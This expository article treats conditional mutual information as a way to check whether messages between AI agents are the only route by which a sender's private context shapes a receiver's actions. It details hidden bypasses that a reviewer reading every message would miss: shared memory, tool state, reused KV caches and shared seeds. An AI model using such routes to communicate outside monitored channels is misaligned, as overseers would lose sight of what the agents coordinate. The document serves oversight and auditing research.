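# Conditional mutual information between a sender's private context and a receiver's actions, given the message

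## The quantity and what it means for a bottleneck to bind

Conditional mutual information (CMI) is a quantity from information theory that measures how much one variable reveals about another when a third is already known. When one AI agent writes messages to another, C can stand for the private context of the agent that writes (the sender), M for the message, and A for the action of the agent that reads it (the receiver). The CMI, written I(C;A|M), is then the average number of bits that the sender's context reveals about the receiver's action once the message is known. If the CMI is zero, the message is a binding bottleneck. If it is above zero, the usual explanation is a bypass, meaning some route other than the message by which the context affects the action.

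*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pair of such agents. A main agent inspects a code repository, the record of earlier failures, tool-call traces and verifier outputs, which make up its broad context C. It then writes a short message M to an executor, which has less room for context and less time. The executor uses M and a limited local view V of the task to choose its action A, which is an edit to one file or a call to one tool.

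System designers have their own reasons to keep the message short. On ContextBench, a benchmark about code context, a small Qwen model acting as executor reached a joint accuracy of 0.633 alone, 0.294 when it received the main agent's raw context, and 0.775 when it received a short message from a larger Qwen model. (The gain is not universal: on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of stateful tools, the same arrangement lowered accuracy from 0.889 to 0.653.)

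An overseer cares about the message for a different reason, which is that a person can read it. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building AI systems out of many deliberately limited agents, and they consider the objection that such a system may be harder to interpret than a single model. They reply that it may be more governable because auditors can observe the traffic between agents directly, "provided that communication is constrained to legible channels" and that someone monitors those channels for manipulation and collusion. This condition requires both that people can understand the channel and that nothing important travels outside it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals mostly with the first requirement. It argues that oversight suffers when the agents' reasoning and communication become illegible, and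 that even when each agent's logs are legible, a reviewer still has to piece together what the whole system did.

I(C;A|M) concerns the other demand. Suppose a reviewer reads every message in the coding system and finds only file names and bug descriptions. If the messages are the only route, then anything in the main agent's context that shaped the executor's edit passed through text the reviewer has read, even if the reviewer didn't understand it. If the executor can also open a scratch file that the main agent writes to, the reviewer has read only part of the communication and doesn't know how large a part.

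### From entropy to conditional mutual information

The entropy of the action, H(A), measures how uncertain the action is before anyone learns anything about the episode:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over all possible actions. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely tools has 3 bits, and an action that never varies has 0. The entropy of a variable is at most the logarithm of the number of values it can take, and equals it only when all values are equally likely. Yao Xie states the general form of this theorem in *Information Theory*.

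The conditional entropy H(A|M) is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average over messages, for someone who has read the message. A particular message may leave its reader less sure than before. (If an executor nearly always runs the test suite, "use your judgement" might do it.) The average cannot go up, though. The mutual information between message and action is the average reduction:

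I(M;A) = H(A) − H(A|M)

Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Information measures*).

Conditional mutual information is the same subtraction with M known on both sides:

I(C;A|M) = H(A|M) − H(A|C,M)

Picture two people who try to predict the executor's next action. One has read the message. The other has read the message and the main agent's entire context. The CMI is the average advantage of the better-informed predictor, assuming that both predict as well as their information allows. Written out over episodes, it is an average log ratio:

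I(C;A|M) = Σ p(c,m,a) log₂ [ p(a|c,m) / p(a|m) ]

The ratio exceeds 1 in episodes where knowing the context would have made the executor's actual action more expected, and is below 1 where it would have made that action less expected. A single episode can therefore contribute a negative amount, but the average cannot be negative.

The reason is short, and it also shows what a zero means. Multiplying the top and bottom of the ratio by p(c|m) turns it into

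p(c,a|m) / [ p(c|m) p(a|m) ]

which compares the real joint behaviour of context and action, at a fixed message, with what that behaviour would be if the two were unrelated. The average log of such a ratio is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes prove with Jensen's inequality that a divergence is never negative, and that it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The CMI is a weighted average of these divergences, one for each message. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero. So I(C;A|M) = 0 exactly when

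p(a|c,m) = p(a|m)

for every context and message that can occur together. This is the definition of conditional independence. For each message the sender might write, the receiver's behaviour has the same distribution whichever of the compatible private contexts lay behind it.

Information theorists write this condition as a Markov chain, C → M → A. The arrows do not imply causation. Tulsiani (2025) points out in *Information and Coding Theory* that if C → M → A is a Markov chain, then so is A → M → C. Reading the reversed chain causally would mean that the executor's edit caused the main agent's context, which is false. Xie and colleagues give the same warning about the chain in their own framework.

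The value is a property of the joint distribution of contexts, messages and actions, not of a single message or pair of models. That distribution depends on the mix of tasks, the prompts and the sampling settings, so changing the mix of tasks may change the value even when the two agents stay the same.

Conditioning can raise mutual information as well as lower it. Tulsiani's example uses two independent fair bits and a third bit that records whether they differ. The first two have no mutual information, but given the third, each determines the other, so their CMI is 1 bit, the maximum possible. Something similar can happen between agents. Suppose the executor acts only on a random bit in its local view, V. The main agent also sees that bit, and its message indicates only whether its own private bit matches. Context and action are independent, but given the message each determines the other,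 so I(C;A|M) is 1 bit even though nothing leaked. Conditioning on V as well corrects this, giving I(C;A|M,V) = 0. The formulas below omit V for brevity, but the arguments still hold if it is added after every conditioning bar.

### Splitting the influence

How much do the context and the message together reveal about the action? The answer is I(C,M;A), and the chain rule for mutual information divides it in two. Start from the definition, then add and subtract H(A|M):

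I(C,M;A) = H(A) − H(A|C,M)
= [H(A) − H(A|M)] + [H(A|M) − H(A|C,M)]
= I(M;A) + I(C;A|M)

I(C,M;A) is the information that the sender's private context C and the message M together carry about the receiver's actions A. It is the sum of I(M;A), the part the message accounts for, and I(C;A|M), the part the context adds once the message is known. When the bottleneck binds, I(C;A|M) is zero.

In a small example, the main agent knows two things, each decided by an independent fair coin toss: which of two files contains a bug, and which of two branches the team will release from. Its private context C is therefore two bits. Its message M names the file but not the branch, so M is the first bit. The executor's action has two parts. It always edits the file named in the message, and it commits to a branch that matches the release branch 90% of the time, even though the message carries no information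 about the branch.

The entropies follow directly:

- H(A) = 2 bits, since all four combinations of file and branch are equally likely.
- H(A|M) = 1 bit. The message settles the file and leaves the branch a coin toss.
- H(A|C,M) = 0.469 bits. Someone who knows the context still cannot foresee the one time in ten when the executor commits to the other branch. This is the entropy of a 90/10 coin, −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1.

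The message accounts for 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and the remainder is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, for a total of 1.531 bits. The log-ratio form gives the same remainder. In nine episodes out of ten, the context raises the probability of the executor's branch from 0.5 to 0.9, which contributes log₂ 1.8 = 0.848. In the tenth, it lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.1, which contributes log₂ 0.2 = −2.322. The weighted average is 0.531. This is the capacity of a noisy binary channel with a 10% error rate, which MIT OpenCourseWare's notes derive in general as one bit minus the entropy of the error.

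The CMI is not proportional to the match rate. If the executor chose the release branch 99% of the time, the CMI would be 0.92 bits. At 75% it would be 0.19 bits, and at 60% only 0.03. Even a CMI of a few hundredths of a bit can be a real dependence, because an attacker, or an auditor with enough episodes, could exploit the difference between a release branch chosen 60% of the time and one chosen 50% of the time.

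The word "influence" can mislead here, because I(M;A) counts everything about the action that a reader could predict from the message, whether or not the executor used the message. If the executor had never opened the message and had found the name of the buggy file in a shared log, I(M;A) would still be 1 bit. For the same reason, the remainder can understate how much information bypassed the message. It includes only what reached the executor from the context and was not also in the message.

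The chain rule works in the other order too, and the result answers a different question:

I(C,M;A) = I(C;A) + I(M;A|C)

I(M;A|C) measures how much the message reveals about the action to someone who already has the context. In the example it is zero because the message is a copy of something in the context, even though the executor followed the message every time. It would still be zero with the branch leak closed, so it cannot detect a bypass.

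Both orders appear in research on chain-of-thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. There the prompt corresponds to the context, the reasoning to the message, and the answer to the action. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) study the information that the reasoning and answer share given the prompt, the counterpart of I(M;A|C), and train models to increase it. They prove that this quantity must be above zero for a monitor to do better with the prompt and reasoning than with the prompt alone, but that a value above zero does not guarantee an improvement. Their model of the process allows the prompt to affect the answer directly, so their measurements don't rule out a bypass around the reasoning.

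*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's reasoning faithful if, given the reasoning, the answer is independent of the instruction. It identifies the information that the instruction and answer share given the reasoning, the counterpart of I(C;A|M), as a quantity to minimise. The paper notes that under this definition the instruction can still affect the answer, but only through the reasoning. Likewise, when a bottleneck binds, the main agent's context may completely determine the executor's action, as long as it does so through the message.

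Xie and colleagues use a third condition of nearly the same form, which is easy to confuse with a binding bottleneck. They call a message Bayes-sufficient if, given the message and the local view, the main agent's context adds no information about the coordination target. In their experiments, the target is the file or tool the executor *should* pick next and the type of action it *should* take. Replacing the target with the executor's actual behaviour gives the condition for a binding bottleneck, I(C;A|M,V) = 0. Either condition can hold without the other. If a vague message leaves out the correct file and the executor, with no other source, guesses wrong, the bottleneck binds even though the message is insufficient. A message can also be sufficient without the bottleneck binding, as when it contains everything the task calls for but the executor also learns the release branch from another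 source.

### A narrow channel can still have a way round it

A strict limit on message length caps the information a message can carry, but it does not by itself make the bottleneck bind. A message of K tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), each from a vocabulary of V′ entries, has V′ᴷ possible values, so its entropy is at most K·log₂ V′ bits. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate this limit for 64 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000, which gives about 17 bits per token, or roughly 1,100 bits in all.

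But the cap applies only to the message. In the two-bit example, the channel carries one bit, the least a useful channel can carry, and the remainder is still 0.53 bits. Shortening the message further would make it account for less of the action without reducing the leak about the branch.

The two properties do useful work together. Since I(C;A) is at most I(C,M;A), the chain rule and the cap give

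I(C;A) ≤ K·log₂ V′ + I(C;A|M)

The total dependence of the action on the private context is at most the capacity of the message plus the remainder. The capacity alone is therefore guaranteed to limit the total only if the remainder is zero. In the example, the action reveals 1.53 bits about the context but the message can hold only 1 bit, so we can conclude from these two numbers alone that the message does not account for all of the dependence.

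That diagnosis can seldom be made when the messages are ordinary text. A cap of 1,100 bits leaves room for four 256-bit encryption keys, while an executor that picks among eight tools can convey at most 3 bits per action, so the cap constrains nothing in practice. Exclusivity, the absence of a bypass, has to be established separately.

Some systems guarantee exclusivity by construction. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) uses a game in which a sender describes a target object and a receiver must select an object using only the message. The conditional mutual information between the target and the selection given the message is therefore zero, regardless of message length, and the researchers could study the sender and the receiver separately.

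In other systems, the channel is both narrow and exclusive, at least for one kind of information flow. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, an essay about models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, describes the ordinary language model this way. Information can pass from the model's later layers back to its earlier ones only through the tokens it writes. Any chain of reasoning with more sequential steps than the model has layers must therefore go through the text, at about 16.6 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000. Messages are not the only channel between two agents that share a file system, a tool server or a memory store.

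A channel can be both exclusive and wide. StateBridge, built by Peng and colleagues, gives the receiving agent the sender's internal vectors instead of words. The token cap does not apply to those vectors, and their capacity depends on numerical precision and how well the receiver can interpret them. If M stands for the vectors, the bottleneck might bind perfectly, but an overseer would have no text to read. Designers have some incentive to build systems this way because, with one small Qwen model, StateBridge averaged 82.4% across five benchmarks, compared with 78.9% for agents that exchanged text.

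### Zeros that come for free

I(C;A|M) can be zero for reasons unrelated to how well the channel is built. The simplest case is a receiver that always does the same thing. If the executor runs the test suite whatever it reads, then H(A) = 0, so the context has no uncertainty to reduce and I(C;A|M) is zero. I(M;A) is also zero, which makes the problem easy to see in the chain-rule split.

If the context C can be recovered from the message M, then H(A|C,M) equals H(A|M), and the CMI is zero whatever the receiver does. It would be zero even if the receiver ignored the message and took everything from a hidden shared file. Xie and colleagues' raw-context arrangement is an example, because the message is the main agent's context. In their receiver-only arrangement, the message is empty, so the CMI reduces to the plain mutual information I(C;A), and any dependence that the receiver's local view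 does not explain came through some other channel.

The same thing happens by accident if every test episode uses the same private context. A constant C carries no information, so the measured value will be zero for any pair of agents.

All of these are instances of one bound. The CMI cannot exceed either H(A|M), the uncertainty about the action given the message, or H(C|M), the uncertainty about the context given the message. If either is zero, so is the CMI, and if either is small, as H(C|M) is when a long message quotes most of the context, the CMI must also be small, with or without a bypass. A reported CMI is hard to interpret without these two figures. In the example of the file and the branch, both were 1 bit, so the remaining 0.53 bits were a little over half the maximum possible.

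## How private context reaches a receiver outside the message

The most reliable way to make a bottleneck bind is to start a fresh model call for the receiver and put nothing in it but the message. A language model's output depends on the text in its context window, on its weights, and on the random numbers that pick each token. With U for those random numbers, the action is a fixed function of the rest:

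A = f(M, V, U)

The weights are part of f because they stay the same from episode to episode. Once M and V are known, only U can still vary. If U is independent of everything on the sender's side, A cannot depend further on C, so I(C;A|M,V) = 0. If the receiver has no view V of its own, this becomes I(C;A|M) = 0. The argument requires no estimation and holds for any model and any amount of training. Every bypass breaks one of its two conditions, which are that the receiver's input consists only of M and V, and that U has no link to the sender.

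Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) built this design into a single model in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. An ordinary reasoning model still has the question in its context when it answers, so it can answer without using its reasoning. Their model reads the question, writes a reasoning text of limited length, and then predicts the answer from that text alone. The question is C, the reasoning is M and the answer is A. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, and the reward was the increase in the correct answer's log probability over what the untrained model assigned it from its own reasoning. For comparison, they trained a second version that also had the question in its context when it answered.

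| Accuracy | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Isolation lowered scores by 3.6 points on average. Most of the drop came from MMLU, perhaps because 150 tokens of reasoning are too few to convey everything that matters in a question and its options.

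Viteri and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning texts. The version with the hidden question lost 25.0 points more accuracy than the other version on ARC-Challenge and 8.9 points more overall, but 1.5 points less on the sums. These tests measure how much the answer depends on the content of the message. They aren't needed to show that the bottleneck binds, because removing the question from the context window already ensures that. The design doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is an honest record, however. The researchers acknowledge that the model could work out the answer while it reads the question and then write a justification, in which case the answer would still pass through the text.

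Some later work leaves the question visible to the receiver. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) values a reasoning trace by the information it adds about the answer for a reader who already has the query. This quantity, I(M;A|C), cannot detect a bypass. CASE, the framework by Wang and colleagues, masks attention inside one model instead of starting a fresh call. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues that on "maximally serial" tasks (roughly, those whose steps must be done in order), accuracy depends entirely on the content of the chain, even when the model can see the question. Replacing the chain with text that a shallow procedure computes from the question lowers accuracy to what the model could reach without reasoning. This is weaker than a binding bottleneck, because a model may need its chain to get the right answer while the question still affects which wrong answer it gives.

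*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tests which parts of a chain matter to a model that extracts the answer from it. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, accuracy was 91.3% with the chain intact, 73.3% with the final answer masked, and zero with every digit masked. Even when the message is the only route by which context reaches the receiver, a few characters can account for most of the message's effect.

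### Memory, retrieval and tools

Deployed agents seldom run in isolation. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the flow of private data through an agent system into stages: the system selects items from a sensitive source, assembles them into the model's context, runs the model, and exposes some output. Private context can begin to bypass the message at selection and assembly, because these stages add text to the receiver's input that the sender never put in its message.

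With shared memory, the main agent in the coding system might save a note about the release while it works. When the executor starts, the software around it looks up the stored records most similar to the task and pastes them into the prompt. Shared files work the same way, except that the executor has to open them. With a retrieval store, a document collection that both agents search, the main agent can add or delete documents and so change the results the executor gets from the same query.

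Tool state is the easiest route to overlook. Tools keep state between calls, such as the working directory, an open browser session or the checked-out branch. This could explain why the executor committed to the correct release branch 90% of the time although the message it received never mentioned branches. The main agent may have checked out the release branch while inspecting the repository, and the executor may usually have committed to whichever branch was current. Neither agent would have written about the branch, so a reviewer could read every message and file without finding the leak.

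Huang and colleagues attacked memory, retrieval and tool systems with queries designed to extract private content. Memory systems leaked nearly all of it. Retrieval systems leaked often but incompletely, and leakage from tools depended heavily on which outputs the system exposed and on the model provider. Because this ranking comes from attacks by an outsider, it may not match how strongly each route affects a receiver during ordinary use.

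The distinction between internal exposure and external leakage carries over. Exposure means that private content enters the computation, and leakage means that an observer can recover it from the output. I(C;A|M,V) measures neither exactly. It is zero if a private note reaches the executor's prompt but never changes what the executor does, and positive if the note shifts the executor's choices, even when nobody could reconstruct the note from them.

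### Why the cached states of a message hold more than its words

Some systems, such as StateBridge, send the receiver the sender's internal states, either with the text or in its place. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen such methods and sorts the states into three main kinds. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. Hidden states are the vectors each layer outputs. The key-value cache (KV cache) stores the keys and values that attention computes for each token at each layer, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. A receiver that gets the sender's cache can continue as if it had read the sender's context itself. According to *KVMARK* (2026), such a transfer eliminates the information bottleneck of text, which loses the sender's internal representations and makes the receiver start again from the words.

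It might seem safe to send only the part of the cache that belongs to the message and hold back the part that belongs to the private context. It isn't safe, because of the order in which a transformer computes things:

1. The model turns each message token into an embedding, which depends only on the token.
2. The first layer computes a key and a value from each embedding and stores them. These depend only on the token and its position.
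3. Attention compares each token with all the tokens before it and adds a weighted mixture of their values to the token's own vector. If the private context stands before the message, every message token's vector now contains some of it.
4. The second layer computes its keys and values from these mixed vectors and stores them too. Later layers do the same, with more mixing each time.
5. Cutting out the message's part of the cache drops the entries for the private tokens. The traces they left in the message's own entries remain.

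A text handoff clears these traces because the receiver goes back to step 1 with its own context in front of the message.

In principle, hidden states can carry a complete trace of the private context. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the hidden state at any position is a function of all the text up to that position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that under certain conditions, which hold for GPT-2, different prompts always produce different hidden states. Under these conditions, the states identify the input exactly, though recovering it efficiently is a separate problem. *KVCOMM* (2025) reports that the cached states of a given text vary substantially with what came before it, which makes simple cache reuse unreliable.

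Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, tested whether a model can actually make use of the traces. They took 100 common surnames, half American and half Japanese, and built a prompt for each that began "My name is" and continued with an unrelated passage. They kept the cached states of the passage only, loaded them into a new prompt that did not contain the name, and asked the model for the name. It gave the correct name at least once in three attempts for 35 of the 100. When they built the caches without a name in front, it never did. (The prompt that produced each cache also asked the model to recall the name, which may have strengthened the effect.)

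In response, they generate reusable caches from a separate request, with no user-specific text before the cached text. The same remedy should work between agents. If the system computes the message's cache from the message text under a fixed prompt, the cache is a function of M and contains no information about C beyond what is in M.

The experiment matters even for systems that officially exchange only text, because operators reuse caches to save computation. Ordinary prefix caching reuses states only when all the preceding text is identical, so the receiver gets exactly the states it would have computed for itself. States reused under a different prefix carry traces of the original prefix to the receiver. A change in the serving software could therefore let private context bypass the message without any change to the agents or their messages. *KVShareArena* (2026) adds that response times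 can also hint at which text is cached, since cached text takes less time to process.

Private inputs are much easier to recover when agents share whole caches, private tokens included. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct one agent's sensitive inputs from the caches it shared. With a small Qwen model and plain cache sharing, the attack succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases across two benchmarks and two arrangements of agents. Their defence, which transforms each cache before transmission, reduced the success rate to between 22% and 26%, with some loss of helpfulness.

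These rates describe what the cache contains, not how the receiver uses it. If the cache K is the only bypass, I(C;A|M,V) is at most I(C;K|M,V) and may be far less. Here M stands for the words. If it stood for a cache that identified the private context, the CMI would be zero regardless of the receiver's actions, as it is for any message that reveals C completely.

### Dependence without a leak

I(C;A|M) can be positive without a bypass, most simply because the agents share information. Suppose both agents can read the same bug report, the message doesn't repeat it, and the executor follows it. Because the main agent's context includes the report, that context helps predict the executor's action even given the message, although the main agent never passed the report on. Conditioning on the receiver's own view V as well corrects this, because the main agent's copy of the report adds nothing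 to the copy already in V.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing groups of agents with single models, separates evidence in the same way. Each agent receives a private part and a part shared by all agents, and every information quantity is conditioned on the shared part. If the private parts add nothing about the correct answer beyond the shared part, no exchange of messages can add anything either, however many rounds it lasts. This result concerns the correct answer rather than the receiver's action, but the reason for conditioning is the same.

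Conditioning on V can also matter when C and V have nothing in common, as in the earlier example of the matching bits. There C and V are independent fair bits, M = C xor V (1 if they differ and 0 if they match), and A = V. The four equally likely cases are:

| C | V | M | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A equals C in every row with M = 0 and is the opposite of C in every row with M = 1. So H(A|M) = 1 and H(A|C,M) = 0, which gives I(C;A|M) = 1 bit. Since V alone determines A, I(C;A|M,V) = 0.

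How large can this kind of error be? By the chain rule,

I(C;A|M) ≤ I(C;V|M) + I(C;A|M,V)

The false part is at most the information that the private context C and the receiver's view V share given the message. This shared information is zero when C and V are independent and the sender writes the message without access to V. In the table it is the full bit, which is possible only because the sender could see the receiver's bit.

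The opposite error is to leave out the message and check whether contexts and actions are correlated. Let C and M be independent fair bits, and let A = C xor M. This could happen if the receiver found the private bit in a shared file and used the message to decide whether to follow that bit or do the reverse. The action is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever C is, so I(C;A) = 0, and a reviewer who compared only contexts with actions would miss the dependence. Given the message, C determines A completely, and I(C;A|M) = 1 bit. The message alone doesn't predict the action either, so the entire bit counts as bypass. Leaving out V can hide a leak in the same way, as when the receiver combines a leaked bit with a random bit from its own view.

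V should contain only what the receiver would have had if the sender had never seen its private context, such as the task prompt and the repository as it stood at the start of the episode. The action is a function of the receiver's full input and its random numbers, so conditioning on the full input makes the conditional mutual information zero for every system, whether or not it leaks. If V includes the scratch file that the main agent wrote to, or the branch it checked out, the measurement no longer detects that bypass, even though it still operates. Anything the sender can alter after the episode starts belongs either in the declared message or on the list of suspected bypasses.

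### Shared weights and shared seeds

Two agents often run on the same model, and copies of a model tend to make similar choices. Identical weights don't by themselves make the receiver's actions depend on the sender's private context, though the similar choices can look like coordination. CMI measures dependence across episodes, and the weights are the same in all of them. The receiver's habits are already part of p(a|m,v) and don't change with the sender's private context.

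If the weights vary across the data, they can link the sender's private context to the receiver's action outside the message. Suppose a log mixes episodes from two versions of a model, and both agents in each episode run the same version. The sender's private notes may then indicate which version wrote them, and the version helps to predict the receiver's action. Analysing each version separately or including the version in V removes this dependence.

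A random seed is different because systems often draw a new one for each episode. Suppose the main agent privately chooses which of two equally good fixes to try first, and the executor later faces the same choice. If both use the same seed, they may make the same choice every time. The main agent's context then predicts the executor's action, with a CMI of up to 1 bit, though neither agent told the other anything. Assigning C at random does not always prevent this. If R is a bit derived from the seed, M = C xor R and A = R, we get the same table of matching bits as before, with R in place of V.

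Giving the two agents separate seeds removes the problem, as does recording the seed as part of V. A shared seed that never changes does not cause the problem, because it is a constant like the weights. An overseer may still want to know about a shared seed, because it would let agents coordinate their random choices without a message.

### Conversations with many turns

In a longer exchange every variable needs a time index. Write Cₜ, Mₜ, Vₜ and Aₜ for the private context, message, view and action at turn t, and Cᵗ for the private contexts from turn 1 up to turn t. The bypass at turn t is then

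I(Cᵗ; Aₜ | Mᵗ, Vᵗ, Aᵗ⁻¹)

The conditional mutual information measures how much the sender's private contexts so far help predict the receiver's next action when the transcript, including the receiver's past actions, is already known.

Conditioning on past actions is necessary because information also flows from the executor to the main agent. Suppose the executor picks one of two test files at random on the first turn and uses the same file on the second. The main agent sees the choice in a log, which adds it to the main agent's private context. That context then predicts the executor's second action perfectly, so the conditional mutual information is one bit even though the main agent did not influence the choice. Conditioning on the first action as well reduces it to zero.

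Treating the whole conversation as one episode doesn't avoid the problem. In this example, I(Cᵀ;Aᵀ|Mᵀ,Vᵀ), where T is the last turn, is also 1 bit, because it counts dependence between an earlier action and the sender's later context. The sum of the per-turn terms is zero, because each term uses only what came before that turn's action.

That sum has a name. James Massey's directed information from a process X to a process Y is

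I(Xᵀ → Yᵀ) = Σₜ I(Xᵗ; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹)

The total bypass is the directed information from private contexts to actions, also conditioned on the messages and views up to each turn. Thomas Schreiber's transfer entropy is closely related, but it usually covers one time step and includes only private contexts that are earlier than the current turn and within a fixed number of past steps. Excluding the current turn and the more distant past can hide a bypass between agents. If the main agent learns something and writes it to a shared file that the executor reads in the same turn, the earlier contexts won't reveal the connection. If the executor retrieves on turn 30 a note that the main agent stored on turn 1, a five-turn window will miss it.

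### Several senders and chains of agents

With more than two agents, the analysis has to condition on every declared message the receiver got, not only those from the sender. Suppose a planner tells a researcher something and the researcher passes it on to the executor in a declared message. Conditioning only on the planner's direct messages to the executor would wrongly count the relayed information as bypass.

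The private contexts also have to be tested together. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's example, three agents each hold an independent fair bit, and the target is the xor of all three. Together the bits give 1 bit of information about the target, but any one or two of them give none. If the three agents wrote their bits to a shared store and a fourth acted on the xor, testing each sender separately would find no dependence between its bit and the action. Asif and colleagues saw a milder version of this with caches. Their defence held up better when they trained it against an attacker who could read all the caches in the system than when they trained it one link at a time. In one four-agent arrangement, attack success was 22% with the first method and 26% with the second.

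How leaks add up along a chain is the subject of Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In their pipeline, agent i receives the previous agent's output Oᵢ₋₁, some public input and a secret Sᵢ of its own, and produces Oᵢ. The secrets are independent of one another, and each agent's output reveals at most εᵢ bits about that agent's own secret. They prove that the final output of N agents then reveals at most

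Σᵢ 2ᴺ⁻ⁱ εᵢ

about all the secrets together. If every agent has the same limit ε, the bound is (2ᴺ − 1)ε, which more than doubles with each added agent. They conclude that sequential execution amplifies leakage and that early agents matter most.

The bound is correct, but the doubling comes from the order in which the proof takes the agents. Their own assumptions give a much smaller bound if the chain rule starts from the last agent:

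I(O_N; S₁,…,S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁,…,S_N₋₁ | S_N)
≤ ε_N + I(O_N₋₁; S₁,…,S_N₋₁)

The second line holds because the last agent learns about earlier secrets only through O_N₋₁, and its own secret is independent of them. Under these assumptions, repeating the step down the chain gives the plain sum ε₁ + … + ε_N, in which every agent's limit counts equally. For five agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, the sum is 0.5 bits, while the published bound allows 3.1 bits.

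Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also present measurements as confirmation of the amplification. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on medical questions, their leakage figure rose from 0.49 nats with two agents to 1.05 with five. Training with a penalty on leakage reduced these values to 0.06 and 0.14. But the figure averages how much each agent's output reveals about that agent's own secret, and the theorem takes those individual amounts as given. The increase suggests that individual agents leaked more in longer pipelines, but it doesn't measure how leaks combine.

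The theorem also assumes that no agent has access to earlier secrets except through the output it receives, so it covers leakage through the messages and leaves bypasses out. For bypasses, the chain rule gives a similar sum. Let C be the first agent's private context, M₁ its message, M₂ the second agent's message and so on, with A the last agent's action. Then

I(C;A|M₁) ≤ I(C;M₂|M₁) + I(C;M₃|M₁,M₂) + … + I(C;A|M₁,…,M_N₋₁)

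Each term measures what one agent's output reveals about C beyond all the messages before it. If an agent has no source of information about C except those messages, its term is zero. The terms can be measured separately, and a large one points to an agent that received private context outside the messages.

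## Representing contexts, messages and actions as variables

In the log of a real agent system, C, M and A are texts, often long, and nearly every text occurs only once. An analyst therefore has to replace them with simpler variables before measuring I(C;A|M). A poor choice of variables can make a bypass appear where there is none, or hide a real one.

### Why raw text defeats direct measurement

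The CMI compares how the receiver acts in different private contexts when the message is the same, so the log must contain the same message sent in different contexts. Suppose an analyst logs 1,000 episodes and every message is different. Each message then has only one recorded action, so the action looks certain given the message, and the estimates of H(A|M) and the CMI are both zero whether or not the system leaks. If messages repeat but contexts don't, the CMI estimate can be too high. The estimated H(A|C,M) is zero, so the estimated CMI equals all of the estimated H(A|M), even if the receiver chose its actions at random.

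Collecting more episodes doesn't help much when messages are long. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the AI company Anthropic's guidance for developers, a subagent typically returns 1,000 to 2,000 tokens to the agent in charge. Messages that long may not recur even when the inputs that produced them are identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the number of GPUs can alter a model's response even when the model always picks the most probable token. The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* describes a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs. The outputs agreed for the first 102 tokens, so a one-line tool call would have been the same every time.

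### Simpler variables and what they lose

The cleanest choice for the private context, C, is an attribute that the experimenter sets. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) built a task in which one agent sees what a customer ordered, another sees a product's specifications, and the team must decide whether they match. The specifications include a connector type, a capacity and a temperature. Because the researchers generated all 64 combinations of order and product, they knew the probability of every private context. However, C then covers only those attributes. A main agent's context also holds tool traces and earlier failures, and the measurement would miss a leak of those.

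The natural choice for the action variable is a parsed tool call or answer, such as the file an executor edits or a yes or no. These values recur often, but parsing drops the wording, and a private detail might appear only in a commit message or code comment.

When there is nothing to parse, an analyst can group texts by meaning. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure. A language model trained to recognise entailment judges whether text 1 implies text 2 and whether text 2 implies text 1. If both hold, the two texts go into the same cluster, and the cluster's label replaces them. This loses every difference within a cluster, and the clusters are only as good as the judge. (A small sample also misses rare clusters, which biases the estimates.)

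The models that judge whether two answers mean the same thing are not very good at it. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence saying the same. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, so clustering would tend to split them. General-purpose sentence encoders made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which only the key fact had been changed.

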